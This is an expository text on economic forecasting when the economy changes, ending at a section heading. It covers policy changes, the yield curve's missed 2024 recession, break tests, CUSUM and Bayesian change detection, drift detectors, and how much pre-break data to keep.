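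Lucas and his critics disagree less than they may seem to. His remedy excluded unannounced changes, and the critics show how much that exclusion matters for forecasting. Hendry finds that most of the sudden shifts in post-war British growth coincided with major changes in economic policy, nearly all of them unexpected. His argument does not imply that structural models give bad policy advice. Hendry and Mizon note that differencing a model leaves its policy implications unchanged. They also show that many combinations of changed coefficients produce almost the same fall in a series, so forecasters cannot tell from a failed forecast which part of the model was wrong.

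### Whether, when and how large

A forecaster facing a possible policy change needs to know whether it will happen, when, and how large its effect will be. Good information about one is of limited use without the others.

Forecasters often get policy changes wrong. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) recounts that the consensus for 2026 was that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates. The cuts never came, and borrowing became more expensive. A buyer who had waited for lower rates had to pay $314 more a month for the same median-priced home.

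The date of a policy change matters because people act before it. US imports surged in early 2025 as firms stocked up ahead of new tariffs, so part of the effect came before the tariffs took effect. A forecaster can include an announced date in a model, but still has to estimate the size of the effect.

Lucas calculated how much the effect of a tax credit for buying equipment can vary with firms' expectations. Firms that believe the credit is permanent have no reason to hurry, because they expect equipment to be as cheap next year as it is now. Firms that believe it will soon end bring purchases forward. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas compared a credit that firms regard as permanent with one that the government offers often but always withdraws after a year. The temporary credit raised the amount of equipment that firms wanted by about seven times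 as much as the permanent one. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one, the ratio was 4.5.

These ratios assume that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas expected slower adjustment to reduce them somewhat, but they are still large enough to make past data a poor guide. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, who produced the leading estimates of the time, treated every credit as permanent. Lucas concluded that the real stimulus from a temporary credit could be several times greater than they had estimated.

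A single best guess also doesn't show the uncertainty about whether the policy will be introduced. If a tariff has a 50% chance of being introduced and would reduce growth by 2 points, a forecast that subtracts the average effect of 1 point will be wrong by 1 point whether or not the tariff is introduced.

### Forecasts that assume a policy path

A conditional forecast gives the expected outcome if policy follows a stated path. Central banks often assume the path of interest rates that financial markets expect, as the Bank of England did for its inflation forecasts in 2021–24. Forecasters then don't have to predict whether the policy will happen.

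Users judging a forecast's error should separate out the part that came from the assumed policy path. Suppose a model forecasts growth as 4 − 0.5 × the interest rate. Assuming a rate of 4%, it forecasts growth of 2%. The central bank instead raises the rate to 6%, and growth is 0.4%, so the forecast missed by 1.6 points. With the actual rate, the model would have forecast 1%, so 1 point of the error came from the assumed path and 0.6 from everything else.

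The calculation works only if people responded to the 6% rate as they had responded to rates in the estimation window. A 6% rate that everyone had expected for a year may have a different effect from a sudden rise to 6%. Lucas likewise argued that forecasts that assume a permanent tax credit are valid only if firms believe the credit is permanent.

Forecasts that assume a particular policy can quickly become obsolete, as happened after the United States announced tariffs on nearly all its trading partners on 2 April 2025. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) *World Economic Outlook* of that month, which was based on the tariffs announced up to 4 April, cut its forecast of US growth in 2025 from 2.7% to 1.8% and raised its inflation forecast by about a percentage point, to 3%. On 9 April the government suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days while raising those on China, and in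 May the two countries sharply reduced their tariffs on each other. US output grew by a little over 2% in 2025 and consumer prices rose by about 2.7%, so the April forecast was somewhat too low on growth and slightly too high on inflation. These modest errors are a poor measure of how well the IMF judged the effect of tariffs, because the tariffs it had assumed did not stay in force.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

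A published forecast can alter the event that it describes. Suppose that inflation would be 6% if nobody reacted, and that a central bank has a target of 2%. For every point by which its published forecast f exceeds the target, the bank and the public take steps that lower inflation by half a point:

outcome = 6 − 0.5 × (f − 2)

If the bank publishes 6%, inflation turns out to be 4%, so the forecast looks 2 points too high even though the model may have predicted exactly what would happen without a reaction. A forecast that allows for the reaction must match the inflation that follows its publication, which happens at about 4.7%. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that the reaction varies smoothly with the forecast. The forecaster has to know the reaction to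 find this forecast, and the reaction may change.

The bank's reaction also distorts the data used to train the model. If the bank always responds in this way, the records contain many warnings of high inflation followed by moderate inflation. A model trained on these records will give the warning signs too little weight. If the bank then relies on the model and stops responding, the risk of high inflation returns.

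Forecasts can affect other forecasters as well. Milo (2026), in *Fed Communication and Market Attention*, analysed more than 300,000 reports by professional forecasters. When the Federal Reserve communicated more, forecasters paid more attention to it and did less independent research on the economy. They predicted the Fed's interest rate better, but the economy and medium- to long-term Treasury yields worse. Their economic expectations also moved towards the Fed's. If many forecasters follow one source, their errors become more alike, and averaging their forecasts removes less of the error.

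### Why market patterns fade

Suppose a share reliably rises by 1% in the last week of each month. A trader who notices this buys a week earlier, and her purchases push the price up then. As others copy her, the gain in the last week shrinks until it only just covers the cost and risk of trading, even though the original pattern was real. Patterns should last longer where trading is expensive, or where the extra return compensates investors for a risk they dislike.

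In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured the decline. They collected 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict differences in share returns. For each variable, they built a portfolio that bought the shares with high predicted returns and sold those with low ones. They compared the portfolio's returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study's data, the gap between the end of those data and publication, and the years after publication.

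Returns from the stock-market patterns were 26% lower in the gap between the end of the original study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. Few investors could have known of a pattern before publication, so the 26% fall is roughly an upper limit on how much of the original finding was luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. Returns fell less for patterns in shares that were risky and hard to trade. Publication weakened the average pattern without eliminating it, though investors would have had to pay trading costs out of the remaining returns.

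Zillow, an American property website, had a related problem when it used its own price forecasts to buy homes. Its Zillow Offers programme made light repairs to the homes and resold them within months, so its profit depended on forecasting prices over that period. On 2 November 2021, Zillow told shareholders in a letter that it was closing the programme. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to receive. It forecast a further loss of $240–265 million in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, wrote that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected. He cited the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices.

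Homeowners' ability to react to each forecast probably added to the difficulty of an unusual market. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so the errors average zero. If owners are twice as likely to accept the high offers, the company overpays by 1.7% on average for the homes it buys. Testing the forecasts on all homes would not reveal this overpayment.

### The yield curve and the recession that did not come

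The term spread is the yield on long-term government bonds minus the yield on short-term ones. Long-term yields partly reflect the short-term interest rates investors expect. If investors expect a weak economy and interest rate cuts, the spread can turn negative, which economists call an inverted yield curve. Liberty Street Economics' *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025), a post on a New York Fed blog, notes that the US spread fell below zero before every recession since the 1950s and only rarely at other times.

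Economists convert the yield curve spread into a probability of recession with a probit regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into a number between 0 and 1. The US yield curve inverted strongly in late 2022. In June 2023 the economics blog Econbrowser (2023) put the probability of a recession in May 2024 at 86%, or 89% when it left out the 2020 recession and the data after it, but no recession came.

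When a model gives an 86% probability of recession, no recession should follow about one time in seven, so a single miss cannot show that the relation had changed. But the miss did make the model worse when economists refitted it afterwards. *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (Chinn, 2026) compares two versions of a model that uses the spread and the short-term interest rate. The version fitted to data from 1960 to 2018 gave a probability above 33% before every recession since 1960 except the one in 2020, but it also gave the false alarm for 2024. The version fitted to all the data gave the same false alarm and missed the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09.

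Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara examined several explanations for the false alarm. The relation might have changed after 2020, investors might have changed the extra yield they demand for holding long-term bonds, the model might lack a variable, or the miss might be chance. In Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), Chinn reports that only adding the debt-service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, improved the fit much. It removed the false alarm and raised the pseudo-R², a measure of fit from 0 to 1, to 0.57, compared with 0.26 for the spread model on the full sample.

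Two details support this explanation. Claudio Borio and colleagues proposed the ratio in 2020, so Chinn and Ferrara did not invent it to explain 2024. A version of the model fitted only to pre-2020 data also predicted the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09, and no recession in 2024. If this explanation is right, the underlying relationship did not break, and the old model failed because it omitted household and business debt costs.

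The evidence from other countries is mixed. In Germany, the term spread alone implied a 70% probability of recession, and Econbrowser's *What Did the German Term Spread Predict for 2024?* (2026) reports that adding the debt-service ratio again removed the apparent false alarm. The alarm may have been correct, since an International Monetary Fund working paper describes a pronounced German recession in 2023–24, but neither the German Council of Economic Experts nor ECRI, a private institute that dates recessions, has declared one. In Canada, the model with the debt-service ratio would still have predicted a recession, according to Econbrowser's *The Canadian Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026). With so few recessions in each country, a variable that fits two of three countries is only a plausible candidate.

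Models based on yields were also uncertain after the tariff announcement. Using data up to 15 April 2025, Liberty Street Economics put the probability that a US recession would start within a year at 51%, with a 68% confidence interval of 39% to 64%. A second model, which added the gap between the three-month yield and its own three-year average, gave 75%, with an interval of 67% to 82%. These intervals come from reshuffling past data 999 times and re-estimating the model, so they measure how precisely past data determine the probability. They do not allow for a policy unlike those in the data, and tariffs could affect these models only through bond yields. Chinn's calculations in September 2026 assumed that no recession had begun by August, an outcome that is compatible with a 51% probability and slightly less so with 75%.

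The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* uses coefficients estimated only from 1959 to 2009 data. The spread was almost zero in June 2025, which gave a 28.7% probability of recession in June 2026. The fixed sample keeps 2020 and 2024 from distorting the model, but it also excludes any evidence that the relation between the spread and recessions has changed since 2009.

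### The 2026 oil shock and year-ahead outlooks

According to Mouynes, the lecturer Jiang Xueqin became famous online for predicting both the 2026 war with Iran and one of its effects, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil exports. He has made hundreds of predictions, most of them wrong or still unresolved, so one success is weak evidence of skill.

Someone who correctly forecast the war could still have been wrong about the price of oil. Brooks (2026), in the investment newsletter *Lessons from 2026*, recalls that some commentators expected $200 a barrel early in the conflict. Prices jumped in March and April and again in September and October, but neither time came near $200. Brooks does not name the commentators, so his account does not show how well forecasters did in general. He also writes that higher oil prices were one reason the Federal Reserve turned towards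 raising interest rates. A forecaster who was right about the war but assumed that the Fed would carry on as before could therefore still have been wrong about bond yields.

Mouynes tried to measure the record of such forecasts more systematically by grading 135 year-ahead outlooks that 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the International Monetary Fund, had published over a decade. She used public scoring rules, and a second researcher scored every outlook independently. Only about 22 outlooks (16%) named the event that later moved markets, and three explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio.

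Independent double scoring reduces the effect of one person's judgement, but the scorers still knew which event had mattered. A share of 16% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of a list that repeats the previous year's risks. Mouynes runs a geopolitical advisory firm, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Her claim that the outlooks have escaped scrutiny because nobody kept score is not quite right. GZERO, a media company owned by the consultancy Eurasia Group, reviewed its parent's list of top risks for 2025, although a publisher tends to grade its own forecasts leniently.

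Share price targets are easier to score because they are numbers. Mouynes found that banks expected gains in 2022, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 19%, and were too pessimistic in 2023, when it rose by 24%. *Nobody Knows Anything* (Kunimoto, 2026) compares Goldman Sachs's original target for the index with its year-end level in each of the last 11 years. The target was too low in eight of those years and within 3% of the actual level only once. Eleven years is a short record, though. If each target were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least eight of the 11 would be too low about 11% of the time.

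## How soon can a break be detected?

Detecting a break as it happens is harder than working out whether and when one occurred in a finished sample. A forecaster receives one observation at a time and needs to know whether the latest few already come from a changed process. Tests designed for finished samples are weakest at the end of the sample, which contains the observations she most needs to test.

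### A break at a known date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test of whether a regression has the same coefficients before and after a given date. The analyst fits the regression to the whole sample, to the data before the date and to the data after it. She then adds up the squared residuals (the gaps between actual and fitted values) from each fit. The test statistic is:

F = [(S − S1 − S2) / p] / [(S1 + S2) / (n − 2p)]

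Here S is the sum for the whole sample, S1 and S2 are the sums for the two parts, p is the number of coefficients and n is the number of observations. Two regressions always fit at least as well as one. The numerator measures the improvement per extra coefficient and the denominator estimates the noise variance, so F is usually close to 1 if nothing has changed.

Suppose we fit a model that consists only of a mean, so p = 1, to 40 quarters of data. The first 20 quarters average 2, the last 20 average 2.9, and S1 + S2 = 38. Both averages are 0.45 from the overall mean of 2.45, so S exceeds S1 + S2 by 40 × 0.45² = 8.1, and F = 8.1 / (38/38) = 8.1. Without a break, F would exceed 4.1 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects a constant mean at the 5% level.

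The critical value of 4.1 is correct only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data, for example because a law changed then.

### A break at an unknown date

Analysts often test a date because the plot seems to jump there. This makes a large F likely even in a series without a break, since each extra date considered is another chance for a random fluctuation to look like a break. The usual solution is to compute F for every date in a range and compare the largest with a higher critical value. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives these values for large samples. For one coefficient at the 5% level, the critical value is 3.79 if the analyst tests only the midpoint, 8.68 if she searches all dates except the first and last 15% of the sample, and 9.71 if she leaves out only 5% at each end. The F of 8.1 in the example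 is therefore significant for a date fixed in advance, but not for one found by searching.

In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) fitted an unbroken trend to US gross national product (GNP) for 1948–87 and used the fitted model to generate 1,000 artificial series without a break. The textbook critical value for his test was 3.1, but the largest F across possible break dates exceeded 10.2 in 5% of these series. With the textbook value, an analyst could find a break in almost all of them. The largest F in the actual GNP data was 6.14, and more than 40% of the artificial series produced one at least as large. Christiano acknowledged that the stricter critical value can miss real breaks, but his less strict alternatives found none either.

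Other changes can distort the results of these tests. Hansen (2012) notes in the lecture slides *Structural Breaks* that a break in the mean or variance of the predictors changes the distribution of the test statistic, even if the relation under test stays the same. According to Casini and Perron, this distortion is mild if the noise variance is constant but can be severe if it changes. Strong correlation between successive errors also makes the tests unreliable.

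One version of the test can become less likely to find a shift in the mean as the shift grows. It estimates the noise variance assuming there was no break, so it counts a large shift as noise. Casini and Perron advise against using this version.

### Several breaks

For a series with several breaks, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron choose the dates that minimise the total squared residuals when each regime has its own coefficients. Trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 2.5 billion for 200 observations and five breaks. But these combinations are all made from the same 20,100 stretches of data, so Bai and Perron's algorithm fits the model to each stretch only once. It then builds up the best division one break at a time. This works because the best division of the data up to some date with three breaks must contain the best division of some shorter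 part with two.

An extra break always improves the fit, so the analyst also needs a rule for how many to accept. The sequential method tests no break against one, then one against two, and so on, until adding a break no longer improves the fit significantly. In simulations, it chose the number of breaks better than information criteria, which subtract a penalty for each extra coefficient from the measure of fit.

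The sequential method can stop too early if a series shifts and later returns to its old level. For example, suppose a series has a mean of 2 for 40 periods, 4 for the next 20 and 2 for the last 40. The best single break removes only a sixth of the variation from the two shifts, so the test of no break against one may not detect a break. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no break with any number up to a limit, usually five. If this test detects a break, the analyst can begin the sequential tests by assuming at least one break instead of none.

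Estimated break dates are uncertain. Adding data from long before or after a break does not make its estimated date more precise, because only observations near the break help locate it. Larger breaks are easier to date. For small breaks, the standard confidence intervals contain the true date less often than they should. A more reliable method gives wider intervals, which sometimes cover the entire sample.

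### Why recent breaks are the hardest to find

Suppose the mean of a series of 100 observations shifts by one standard deviation of the noise. If the shift comes in the middle, it contributes about 25 to the test statistic, far above the critical value of 8.68. If only four observations follow the shift, it contributes about 3.8, because an average of four observations is imprecise, and a forecaster would probably miss it.

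Conventional tests that compute a statistic for each possible break date and take the largest cannot search the whole sample. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* notes that the largest statistic diverges to infinity if every date is included, which leaves the test without a usable critical value. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, reports that most applications exclude the first and last 15% of the observations. With 40 years of quarterly data, the search then leaves out the last six years.

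US productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, but van Norden's review of the research finds that economists' opinion shifted only around 2000. One author with data up to the third quarter of 1998 still thought it too early to tell whether growth had sped up. A formal test on data up to April 2001 found a break, but dated it to 1994 for some series and 1997 for others.

Data revisions add to the uncertainty. Another model of US productivity estimated the probability that growth had been in a low phase in early 2006. The estimate was well under 10% in September 2006, well over 95% by December 2008, and under 60% fifteen months later. Van Norden also applied a test designed to detect breaks near the end of a sample to Canadian productivity figures as Statistics Canada first published them. The evidence for a slowdown since 1990 changed considerably from year to year as the agency revised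 its figures and added new observations.

A forecaster also wants to repeat the test whenever new data arrive, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Repeated tests use overlapping samples, so they are not independent and the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, point out that standard break tests were not designed for repeated use. Monitoring methods set the alarm threshold to account for this repetition.

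### Cumulative sums

The best-known monitoring rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for checking the quality of factory output. To detect a rise in the mean, the forecaster updates a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the new observation minus the normal mean, divided by the normal standard deviation. The rule raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. While the mean is normal, S falls by 0.5 per period on average but cannot go below zero, so old observations do not build up a large negative total. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, S grows by 0.5 per period on average and reaches 5 after about ten periods. A second total with the signs reversed detects a fall in the mean.

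*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, applies the rule to simulated data with a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher from observation 8 onward.

| Observation | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.498 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 1.952 | 1.593 |
| 9 | 1.892 | 2.985 |
| 10 | 1.860 | 4.346 |
| 11 | 1.136 | 4.982 |
| 12 | 1.431 | 5.913 |

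The alarm comes at observation 12, the fifth after the shift. None of the 15 observations is more than three standard deviations from the normal mean, so a rule that checked each value against that limit would not have raised an alarm.

SAS, a statistical software company, publishes tables of the average time to an alarm. With k = 0.5 and different thresholds, a rule that looks only for rises performs as follows:

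| Threshold h | Observations between false alarms | Observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

Raising the threshold by 1 delays detection by two observations and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. No threshold gives both immediate detection and no false alarms, so the forecaster has to choose a compromise. Looking for falls as well as rises halves the time between false alarms, from 931 observations to 465, but leaves the delay at 10.4 observations.

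The detection delay depends more on the size of the shift than on the threshold. The next table compares the two-sided cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) with a rule that raises an alarm for any observation more than three standard deviations from the mean. The first row gives the average time to a false alarm and the other rows give the average delay, all in observations.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Cumulative sum | Three-standard-deviation rule |
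|---|---|---|
| None | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 155.2 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

How long these delays last depends on how often data arrive. A road sensor that reports every five minutes would reveal a shift of one standard deviation in under an hour, and would give a false alarm in either direction about every 39 hours. For quarterly data, such as the errors of the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, ten observations take two and a half years. False alarms would be more than a century apart, so a lower threshold would make sense.

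The tables assume that the observations are independent and that the forecaster knows the mean and standard deviation before any break. In a series with persistence, a single shock affects several observations in a row, and the total can cross the threshold without a break. Forecasters therefore often monitor the model's one-step forecast errors, which are uncorrelated if the model is correct.

In the earlier worked example, the model's errors averaged 2 after the mean shifted. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the cumulative sum would detect this after about four observations. Greater persistence makes a shift harder to detect, because the errors average only (1 − r) times the size of the shift. With r = 0.9, even a shift of 5 produces errors averaging 0.5, and detection takes about 38 observations.

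### Bayesian change-point detection

The cumulative sum gives a yes-or-no answer. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for each possible run length, meaning the number of observations since the last break. For each new observation, their algorithm takes four steps:

1. For every possible run length, calculate how probable the new observation is, given only the data in that run.
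2. Multiply the result by the current probability of that run length.
3. Assign a share 1 − H of this product to a run that is one observation longer. Assign the remaining share H to a run length of zero, meaning that a new run starts with the next observation.
4. Divide all the values by their total, so that they add up to 1.

H is the hazard, the probability that a break occurs at any given observation. If breaks are equally likely at every observation and come every 100 observations on average, H is 0.01.

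In one example, a series has a long-established mean of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. H is 0.01, and after a break the new mean comes from a normal distribution centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 3. If the next four observations all equal 4, the probability that a break has occurred is 2% after the first, 11% after the second, 43% after the third and 83% after the fourth. If the first observation were 6 instead, it alone would raise the probability to 81%.

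The forecast is the average of the forecasts for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. In the example it rises from 2.03 after the first observation of 4 to about 3.6 after the fourth. The forecaster therefore does not have to choose a threshold or a single break date, although the assumed hazard has an effect similar to that of a threshold. A higher hazard makes the forecast react faster to both real breaks and random shocks.

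Adams and MacKay tested the algorithm on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where the mean jumps between layers of rock. The estimated run length dropped to near zero at the abrupt changes. The predicted uncertainty also rose after each change, as it should when there are few observations from the new regime.

They also applied it to daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from mid-1972 to mid-1975, looking for changes in variance. Their plot marks three events: the conviction of two men in the Watergate affair, the start of the Arab oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. These events are weak evidence of accuracy, because three years contain many events that could be matched to a change in the market.

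The basic version assumes that observations within a run are independent and that the parameters after a break are unrelated to those before it. A persistent series needs a model that allows for dependence within each run. The number of possible run lengths grows with the data, but the algorithm can discard the least likely ones, for example those with a combined probability below 0.0001.

### Watching errors or watching inputs

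Machine-learning researchers have developed many drift detectors for streams with thousands of observations. Most monitor the errors of a predictive model. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection (2026)* divides these error-based detectors into methods borrowed from industrial quality control, methods that compare windows of data, and ensembles that combine several detectors.

ADWIN, a widely used method that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, keeps a window of recent errors. It tries many points at which to split the window and compares the average error before each split with the average after it. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN raises an alarm and discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the errors are stable and shrinks after a change.

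Other detectors monitor the model's inputs. Their alarms can be irrelevant to a forecaster because a change in the inputs need not make the forecasts worse. If a model of electricity demand has learned the correct response to temperature, an unusually hot summer changes the inputs but not the accuracy. For the same reason, the measured severity of a shift did not predict the harm to forecasts in an audit of forecasting models. These detectors can also miss concept drift if the inputs look the same as before.

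Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, argue that only a loss of accuracy calls for action, so a detector should respond to rising errors and ignore falling ones. This rule is sensible for deciding when to repair a model. But a forecaster may also want to know when her errors shrink, because her prediction intervals are then too wide.

How soon a detector finds a break in forecasts also depends on whether it monitors the signed errors or only their size. With noise of standard deviation 1, a bias of 0.5 moves the average signed error from 0 to 0.5 but raises the mean absolute error only from 0.80 to 0.90. A detector that monitors signed errors therefore finds a small location shift much sooner. A change in the noise variance affects only the size of the errors.

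The main disadvantage of monitoring forecast errors is that the forecaster has to wait for the outcomes. The error of a two-year-ahead forecast is known only after two years, whereas the inputs are available immediately. She can shorten the wait by monitoring the same model's one-step forecasts, although a break may affect the two horizons differently.

### How well drift detectors work

Detectors are hard to score on real data because the true break dates are rarely known. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled each of seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted artificial changes at random points. They ran 50 trials for each type of change. All the tasks were classification, in which a model assigns each observation to a category.

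The table gives the F1 scores of six detectors for abrupt changes, averaged over the datasets. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of changes that were detected), and 1 is a perfect score.

| Detector | What it monitors | Input columns reordered | One category relabelled as another | One category made rarer | High values of one input removed |
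|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | Errors | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| ABCD | Errors | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| CUSUM | Errors | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

ABCD(X), which applies the ABCD method to the inputs, was almost perfect when the input columns were reordered. It missed every case of relabelling, in which the inputs stayed the same but the correct answers changed. The error-monitoring detectors picked up all four types of change to some degree, but none did so reliably.

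Gradual changes were harder to detect. Only 3–10% of ADWIN's alarms were correct for these changes, depending on the type, compared with 9–33% of SEED's. The GMA detector caught nearly every change, but only 5–8% of its alarms were correct, so most retraining triggered by them would be unnecessary.

These scores also allow long delays. Cerqueira and colleagues accepted an alarm up to 500 observations after the change ended in the smallest dataset and up to 2,500 in the largest ones, and few economic series are that long.

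Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 real and synthetic datasets, and no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most changes and was among the fastest, but it tended to raise false alarms. Page-Hinkley, a variant of the cumulative sum, and DDM, which raises an alarm when the error rate climbs, gave fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. Choosing the threshold h involves the same trade-off between speed and false alarms.

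The two studies disagree about some detectors. Page-Hinkley was competitive overall in the comparison by Iovine and colleagues, but one of the worst in the comparison by Cerqueira and colleagues, with F1 scores of 0.09 or less for abrupt changes. The studies used different data and scoring rules. Iovine and colleagues also kept each detector's default settings, while Cerqueira and colleagues tuned them on the other datasets.

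Results also depend on the model that produces the errors. On one synthetic dataset, DDM averaged 238,456 observations between false alarms when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, and 1,408 when it monitored a decision tree. A detector's published false-alarm rate is therefore of little use for predicting how it will behave with another model.

Both comparisons are more favourable than real forecasting because they assume that the correct answer arrives immediately after each prediction. Cerqueira and colleagues also shuffled their data, which made the test more favourable still by removing all dependence between successive observations. Their results therefore do not show how the detectors cope with seasons or persistence, which can look like drift.

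### Does detection improve the forecasts?

Eklund and colleagues tested whether monitoring for breaks helps a forecaster, using simulations and many British and American economic series. Their detector adds up one-step forecast errors and raises an alarm when the total crosses a boundary that allows for repeated testing. Until an alarm, the forecaster uses a model estimated on all the data. After an alarm, she waits until there are enough new observations to estimate a second model, then combines the two forecasts, steadily increasing the weight on the new model until it replaces the old one.

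Monitoring improved the forecasts only slightly, and Eklund and colleagues preferred methods that adapt without trying to detect a break. They write that monitoring can be difficult because small breaks are hard to find, alarms come late and the estimated dates are imprecise. Their procedure also treats the date of the alarm as the date of the break. If the alarm comes ten observations late, the procedure leaves out the ten observations that would have been most useful for estimating the new model.

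## How much of the past should a model keep after a break?

A forecaster who knows a break has occurred still has to decide how much of the earlier data to use. Those data come from a process that no longer operates, so using them biases her estimates. If she discards them, she may have only a handful of new observations, and her estimates will be noisy.

### Bias against noise

Take a series without persistence, whose values are a mean plus noise with standard deviation s. The mean has shifted by d. The forecaster estimates the new mean by averaging the n observations since the shift with the last m observations before it. The expected squared error of her estimate is:

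(m/(m + n))² × d² + s²/(m + n)

The d² term is the squared bias. A share m/(m + n) of her data is centred d away from the new mean, which shifts the average by that share of d. The rest is the variance of an average of m + n observations, which falls as she adds data.

Suppose the mean of a series shifts by d at a break, and the observations vary independently around the mean with standard deviation s. Averaging ten observations from after the break estimates the new mean with a mean squared error of 0.100s². If d is 0.3s, including ten observations from before the break lowers the error to 0.0725s². If d equals s, including even two old observations raises it to 0.111s².

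The error is smallest when old observations make up a share s²/(2n·d²) of the data, where n is the number of new observations, d is the size of the shift and s is the standard deviation of the noise. With ten new observations and a shift of 0.3s, this share is 56%, or about 12 old observations. With 50 new observations, it falls to 11%, or about six. If the shift is as large as s, the best number of old observations is less than one even with only ten new ones.

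A bad choice can raise the forecast error much more than a good choice lowers it. The next observation has its own noise, which adds s² to the squared forecast error whatever the estimate. In the example with the small shift, keeping ten old observations cuts the squared forecast error from 1.100s² to 1.0725s², or by 2.5%. If the shift is as large as s and the forecaster keeps 90 old observations, the squared error rises from 1.10s² to 1.82s², or by 65%.

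She also cannot measure the shift d well, because an average of ten observations has a standard error of 0.32s. She can hardly tell a shift of 0.3s from no shift or from one of 0.6s.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that the same trade-off exists in regressions with one or more breaks, and that using data from before a break can be optimal. Their analysis assumes that past shocks to the outcome do not affect the predictors, which is not true of autoregressions because their predictors are past outcomes.

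*Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* examines this choice for autoregressive models. The best window depends on the size of the break, which parameters changed, and whether persistence rose or fell. The direction can matter because estimates of persistence from short samples tend to be too low. Including data from before the break offsets some of this error if persistence has fallen, but makes the error worse if persistence has risen.

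The best window also changes over time. *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window* proposes choosing it with reversed cumulative-sum procedures, which work backwards from the latest observation.

### Windows, discounting and averaging

Many forecasters apply a fixed rule instead of estimating the date and size of each break. An expanding window keeps all the data, while a rolling window keeps only a fixed number of the most recent observations.

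Discounting keeps every observation but gives old ones less weight. An observation j periods old gets a weight proportional to (1 − λ)^j, where the forecaster chooses λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.05, an observation 60 periods old gets less than 5% of the weight of the latest one.

Averaging over windows means making a forecast from every possible window that ends with the latest observation, then taking the mean of these forecasts. Recent observations fall inside more of the windows, so they count for more. The forecaster does not have to choose a window length or a value of λ.

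The next table gives the expected squared error of the mean estimated under each of these rules, in units of s², for 100 observations of the series without persistence. The last ten observations come after the shift.

| Rule | No shift | Shift of 0.3s | Shift of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 observations | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.820 |
| Last 60 | 0.017 | 0.079 | 0.711 |
| Last 20 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.300 |
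| Last 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Discounting, λ = 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.382 |
| Discounting, λ = 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Average over all windows | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.474 |

For the small shift, slow discounting and averaging over windows both have lower error than the best single window, whose error is 0.072. Both methods reduce the influence of the old data without discarding it. For the large shift, they react too slowly, and a short window or fast discounting forecasts better. But if nothing has changed, a short window or fast discounting has five to eleven times the error of the full sample.

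### How the rules compare in tests

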